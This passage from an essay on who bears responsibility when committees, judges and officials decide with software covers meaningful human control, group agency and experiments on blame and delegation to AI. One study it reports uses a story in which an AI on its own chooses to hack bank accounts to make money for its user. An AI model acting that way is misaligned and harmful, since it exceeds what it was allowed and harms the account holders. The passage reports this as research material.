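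They set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It was right about most pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A grants screen that had learned to favour famous universities would fail the tracking condition in the same way, even if it picked many good projects.

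The tracing condition requires that a system's actions always be traceable to at least one person who designed or operated it. This person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive. Likewise, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. If the designers made that check impossible, they are responsible instead.

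On this theory, an officer who accepted a workload of five seconds a file without objecting might bear some responsibility for the results. If the officer had no realistic chance to object, the managers who set the workload would be responsible. Software that works alone can also meet the theory's standard. A program that rejects late applications might be under meaningful human control if it recognises valid extensions and someone who understands the program takes responsibility for its rules.

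The theory's weakness is that it leaves open whose reasons the software should follow. A scientist on the committee may care only about a project's quality, while the foundation also wants to support poorer regions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about this, and that a system under meaningful control can still pursue bad goals.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, likewise looks for responsibility among those who design and authorise a system. He argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only results, while others have already chosen the objectives and trade-offs. This argument fits Robodebt well. He also counts Allegheny's risk score as delegated authority, which is less convincing because the screeners there often overrode it.

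### Groups as agents

Another answer is to hold the group itself responsible. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* places them among those who judge whether a group is an agent by looking for a decision procedure that lets it form and pursue its own aims rationally. On such views, BP can be to blame for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill without this settling whether any particular employee is also to blame.

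A problem List calls the discursive dilemma helps explain why a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose the foundation rejects a proposal only if the plan is unworkable and the team is inexperienced. Three reviewers vote on each point separately.

| | Plan unworkable? | Team inexperienced? | Would reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
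| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | The rule says yes |

The foundation rejects the proposal, although two of the three reviewers would have kept it. The decision comes from the rule the foundation adopted for combining their answers.

*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* quotes Pettit, who holds that a group can cause harm without any member being fully fit to be held responsible. The members may be blamelessly ignorant, for example, or reasonably believe that they could make no difference. Pettit's point applies to the secret ballot. The drawback of sanctioning the group instead is that the sanctions fall on people who had no part in the decision. If the foundation pays compensation, it has less money for next year's applicants.

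List extended the idea to AI in a 2021 paper. According to *Tragic Choices*, he argued that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems much like group agents and give them a form of moral and legal responsibility. A screening model with one threshold would hardly qualify. Even for a more capable system, lawmakers and courts would have to decide what it could pay and who would answer questions for it, as they already do for companies.

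### The same four versions under each theory

The table applies these ideas to the wrongful rejection. Most entries are inferences, since these philosophers did not write about grants committees. The row for Elish shows who is likely to be blamed, not who deserves it.

| | Software alone | One reviewer who can override | Three reviewers, each with a veto | Three simultaneous votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
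| Counterfactual definition | No person at this stage | The reviewer | All three | None of the three |
| Matthias | Nobody, if the software learned to do something its makers could not foresee | The reviewer, if they could really control the result | Each reviewer who could really control the result | No gap of his kind if the voters understood what they were deciding |
| Elish | Whoever is nearest, possibly the applicant | The reviewer | Probably the last to sign | The members whose names are public |
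| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Those who designed or approved it | The reviewer, if they had the knowledge and capacity to judge; otherwise those who set up the review | The same test for each reviewer | Voters who could judge the case, and those who set up the vote |
| List | The foundation | The foundation, and perhaps the reviewer | The foundation, and perhaps the reviewers | The foundation, even if no voter is responsible |

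The table includes the applicant because Elish extends her idea to people outside the system, such as the other drivers who took the blame for accidents with Google's self-driving cars. Michigan's unemployment agency treated claimants similarly.

The theory of meaningful human control is the fairest way to judge a single reviewer, because it considers whether the person could really have done the job. Applying it takes an investigation, though, while the counterfactual definition requires only the rules of the process, so a designer can apply it before anything has gone wrong. The foundation could use the counterfactual definition to repair the secret ballot by letting any one member send a rejected application on to the experts. Each member could then prevent a wrongful rejection, and all three would be responsible if none of them did. The experts would have more weak proposals to read,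 and the members would still need enough time with each file to know when to send it on.

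## Whom people blame, and who shifts blame

A theory of responsibility may imply that nobody is responsible for a committee's decision, but the people it harmed may still want to blame someone. Researchers have run experiments on whom observers blame, whether decision-makers use software to avoid blame, and which mixtures of people and software the public accepts. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a judge may follow a program's recommendation in the hope of avoiding blame, even if the public would blame the judge just as much.

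### Blame within a voting group

Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, studied blame in groups of five voters and five recipients at a German university. The voters voted one after another, and the majority decided how to divide 50 points worth real money. In one version, a fair division gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1. A recipient who had seen every vote could then give up a point to punish or reward individual voters.

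When recipients could only punish, they took an average of 4 points from the voters after an unfair outcome and 1.4 after a fair one. They mainly punished the members who had voted for the unfair division. The pivotal voter, whose vote gave that division a majority, lost an average of 1.52 points, compared with 1.18 for the first member to vote for it and 0.99 for the second. Recipients also punished members who voted for it after it had won, though less.

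How a member voted explained the punishment better than whether the vote was pivotal. When recipients could reward as well as punish, they treated the pivotal voter no differently from the first two voters. The averages don't show the large differences between recipients. Half of those who could only punish did so rarely or never.

These reactions do not match the counterfactual definition of responsibility. When the first three members all voted for the unfair division, the recipients punished all three, although nobody is responsible under that definition.

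### Handing a task to a machine

The voting experiment involved no software, but Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people can escape punishment by giving a task to a machine. Their 149 participants each solved ten visual logic puzzles, then decided whether another person's payment would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for about half of them, and for the rest an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room.

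The person whose payment was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, with ten points worth one euro. Even after a bad result, people raised it on average. In the machine group, they added 8.5 points if the decision-maker's own answer was wrong and 13 if the algorithm's was, a statistically significant difference. In the group with human delegates, they added 7.3 and 8.3 points, which was not a significant difference.

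Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, but their tests compare choices within each group, so they do not show that a machine protects people more than a human delegate does. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a difference between the groups as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in five. People in the machine group also added about 3 points more for a good result if it came from the algorithm. That difference was not significant either, but it could mean that they simply approved of using the algorithm, whatever the result.

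### Judges who follow or reject an algorithm

Judges are in a different position because they keep the final decision. Legal scholars have predicted that a judge who follows an algorithm's bad advice will escape some of the blame, and that one who rejects good advice will be blamed more. Two survey studies tested this with about 4,200 Americans, who read about a judge giving probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others the judge had followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. The first study also included advice from a probation officer.

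In the first study, people placed slightly more blame on a judge who had received the algorithm's advice than on one who had decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale if the judge followed the advice and 6 per cent if the judge rejected it. Advice from the probation officer made about as much difference. People also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. The second study found smaller differences in the same direction, none of them statistically significant.

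The surveys therefore don't support the idea that an algorithm protects a judge from public blame. Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, which may explain the slight increase in blame. When a judge rejected the advice, participants who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted them least. The surveys covered only mistaken releases, because nobody can know whether a defendant in prison would have reoffended.

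Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about the adviser instead of the judge. They showed about 200 people real defendants' cases in which an AI program or a person had advised a judge on bail, and showed about 200 others cases in which the program or person had made the decision. Participants blamed the AI and the person about equally in both roles. They assigned the person more responsibility for the task itself, such as having the authority to prevent further offences.

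Lima and colleagues found that participants blamed AI and human advisers equally, but they did not ask about the judge, so their study does not show whether participants blamed the judge too. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its conduct, and they expected this of AI as well as people.

### Sharing a task with AI

People can also hold a person more responsible when that person works with AI, according to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants. They were not told which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was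 an AI rather than a person.

This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In one study, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and argue that this led them to hold the person more responsible. The result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that participants assigned the responsibility to themselves. But the researchers did not preregister the studies, and participants faced no consequences for accepting responsibility for an imaginary mistake.

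How much the AI chooses for itself also affects how people assign blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied this in a story about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. The table shows the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
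| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the method. Letting it also choose the goal made almost no further difference. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave instructions and a person did the hacking, participants saw the person as the greater cause. In another version, they gave the AI's developer a large causal role, which reduced the user's share but not the AI's.

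### Why the findings on blame differ

Some of the conflict arises because the experiments make different comparisons. Feier and colleagues compare a person whose delegate failed with a person who failed alone. The judge surveys compare a judge who had advice with one who had none, and Nyilasy and colleagues compare an employee who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. An official could therefore be blamed a little less for a machine's error than for their own, but more than if a colleague had shared the work.

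The task explains more of the conflict. People seem to blame whoever they think chose the harmful act. The algorithm in the puzzle experiment worked alone, and the AI in the second hacking story picked the crime, so some blame moved away from the person. A judge who receives advice still makes the choice and keeps the blame. When people aren't told who made the mistake, as in the bank story, they probably assume the human was in charge. Carro and Lagnado provide the best evidence for this explanation, because they changed the AI's role while keeping the crime the same. No single experiment has tested it across all these settings.

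Findings about blame also depend on how it is measured. When people rate the judge and the algorithm on separate scales, they can blame both as much as they like. The recipients in the voting experiment had at most seven points to distribute, so punishing one member severely left fewer points for punishing the others. An organisation that dismisses one person after a scandal has a choice more like the recipients'.

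Real stakes are a less convincing explanation for the differences between studies. The two experiments with real money both found that people adjust punishment to what each party did, but one of them did not involve a machine. The studies without real money disagree with one another, so the absence of stakes cannot explain all the differences. Stakes may matter more when people judge themselves. Participants who readily accept responsibility for an imaginary loan might be less willing if accepting it cost them a bonus.

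### Whether decision-makers delegate to avoid responsibility

In two experiments, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants a choice they might prefer to avoid, between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both donations can prevent deaths. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision. Depending on their group, they could delegate it to another participant or to an AI. Those who delegated would never learn the result. Where the decision was real, the researchers paid the donation for about one participant in ten.

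Most people in every group kept the decision themselves, but more delegated it to an AI than to another participant. In the first experiment, mainly with students, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. This could mean that people who feel less responsible are more willing to delegate. The second experiment offers a better test, because some participants knew their decision was hypothetical. When the decision was real, participants delegated to the AI more often (29.7 per cent, compared with 25.9 when it was hypothetical) and to a person less often (15.9 per cent, compared with 20.7).

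Hüholt and Szech suggest that people convince themselves the AI is capable so that they have a respectable reason to give up the decision. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability slightly higher when the decision was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when it was not (2.63). Participants who could delegate only to a person rated AI the same in both cases.

Taken at face value, the students' own explanations suggest instead that they chose the AI because they trusted it. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent said it would decide better, and 19 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 and 44 per cent. The students may have been justifying themselves, as Hüholt and Szech believe, but people who honestly trusted the AI would give the same answers.

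Two features of the design also limit the conclusion. The human delegate was an ordinary participant, so the result does not show that people would prefer an AI to a qualified colleague. Participants who kept a real decision had 20 seconds to make it, whereas those with a hypothetical decision never had to choose. This time pressure might have encouraged delegation, but it would not explain why delegation to a person fell.

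In Feier and colleagues' experiment, 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person. This gap of ten percentage points is about the same as in Hüholt and Szech's experiments. It was not statistically significant, but with only 149 participants, the study was probably too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

### Recommendations to Kentucky's judges

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies real bail decisions in Kentucky. The state scored each defendant's risk from 0 to 24 and grouped the scores as low, moderate or high, according to *Who decides*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. Judges already saw these scores. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for cases below a cut-off score, according to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a summary of an earlier draft of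 the paper in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous.

This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. For example, if judges had been lenient in 30 of every 100 such cases, a recommendation would raise that to about 39 to 42. An earlier version of the paper (Albright 2024) put the increase at 50 per cent.

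Albright considers the results consistent with judges expecting to be held less liable for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. In the 2024 version, Albright called this "reputational cover" for visible mistakes, such as releasing someone whom the police later arrest for a violent crime. But a change in decisions does not show why the judges changed them. They may have treated the recommendation as official policy, or followed it without much thought, as people with automation bias do. In the more cautious abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

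If the judges did want protection from blame, the surveys suggest that the public would not have given it to them. The judges may have misjudged public opinion, or worried more about colleagues, superiors and newspapers, whose reactions the surveys did not measure. Whatever the judges' motive, an organisation that adds a recommendation to a risk score should expect it to change decisions, even if it contains no new information about the case.

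### Which arrangements the public accepts

People can accept a way of making decisions and still blame someone when it goes wrong. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people about three ways of making EU decisions: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians choosing among options an AI had suggested. Participants judged how democratic each arrangement was (input legitimacy), how good the process was (throughput legitimacy) and how good the results were (output legitimacy).

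Participants considered decisions by politicians alone the most democratic. The study found no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI on the process or the results. Participants tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. So they cared most about whether politicians kept the final choice.

Six years later, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) found almost the same pattern for energy policy. People rated human decisions slightly higher than mixed ones on input legitimacy, with no detectable difference on process or results. Describing energy as a security threat did not significantly change this. This suggests that the earlier result was not specific to the EU or to the AI of 2020, though people may see differences in process or results that went undetected.

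The mixed arrangement in the EU study is close to level 3 on the ten-level scale. Participants accepted it even though politicians might never see a good option that the AI left out. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the politicians had effective control, and participants might withdraw it if they learned of a serious omission.

Acceptance also depends on whether people make the decision or are affected by it. Hüholt and Szech describe a study of an imaginary layoff in which the affected employees preferred a human decision-maker, while people deciding for themselves were more willing to delegate to AI than people deciding for someone else. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person. This seems to contradict the leniency that Gogoll and Uhl later found with Feier. The tasks may partly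 explain the difference, because the earlier experiment used arithmetic, which people expect machines to do well, while the later one used visual puzzles to make an error more believable.

### From single decision-makers to committees

Most of this research concerns one person, alone or with one machine. The voting experiment is the only one described here in which a group made the decision, and it involved no software. Applying the other findings to a committee therefore requires some guesswork.

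If the grants committee reads a program's recommendation and then votes, its members are in much the same position as the judge, and applicants would probably blame them in full for a bad decision whether or not they had followed the software. If the software rejects applications alone, the foundation's position is closer to that of the participants who delegated their puzzles, and observers might be slightly more lenient. Applicants can single out the pivotal member only if the committee publishes its votes and their order, so after a secret ballot they are more likely to blame every member whose name they know.

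Committee members can also avoid responsibility without software by leaving the decision to one another. In the voting experiment, 63 voters had chosen the unfair division when deciding alone. When these voters came third, after two votes for the unfair division, they voted for it in only 51 per cent of cases, often leaving someone else to settle the matter. Anselm and colleagues also found that voters took longer to decide when their vote could decide the outcome.

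Software could make this easier. Under the rule considered earlier, in which a program settles every three-to-two vote, no member has to cast the deciding vote in a close case. Members would probably also most like to delegate close cases. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, 41 per cent of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. But a member who already shares responsibility with four colleagues may feel less need to share it with a program. An experiment could test this by adding an AI recommendation to the voting game.

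The Kentucky finding applies most directly, because committee members also worry about visible mistakes. A grant that ends in fraud may reach the newspapers, but nobody can show that a rejected project would have cured a disease. If members want protection from blame, a recommendation to fund a risky project could make them more willing to approve it, and a recommendation to reject it could make them reluctant to disagree. The foundation would then influence their votes by choosing the score at which the software recommends funding, even if members could see the same scores without a recommendation.
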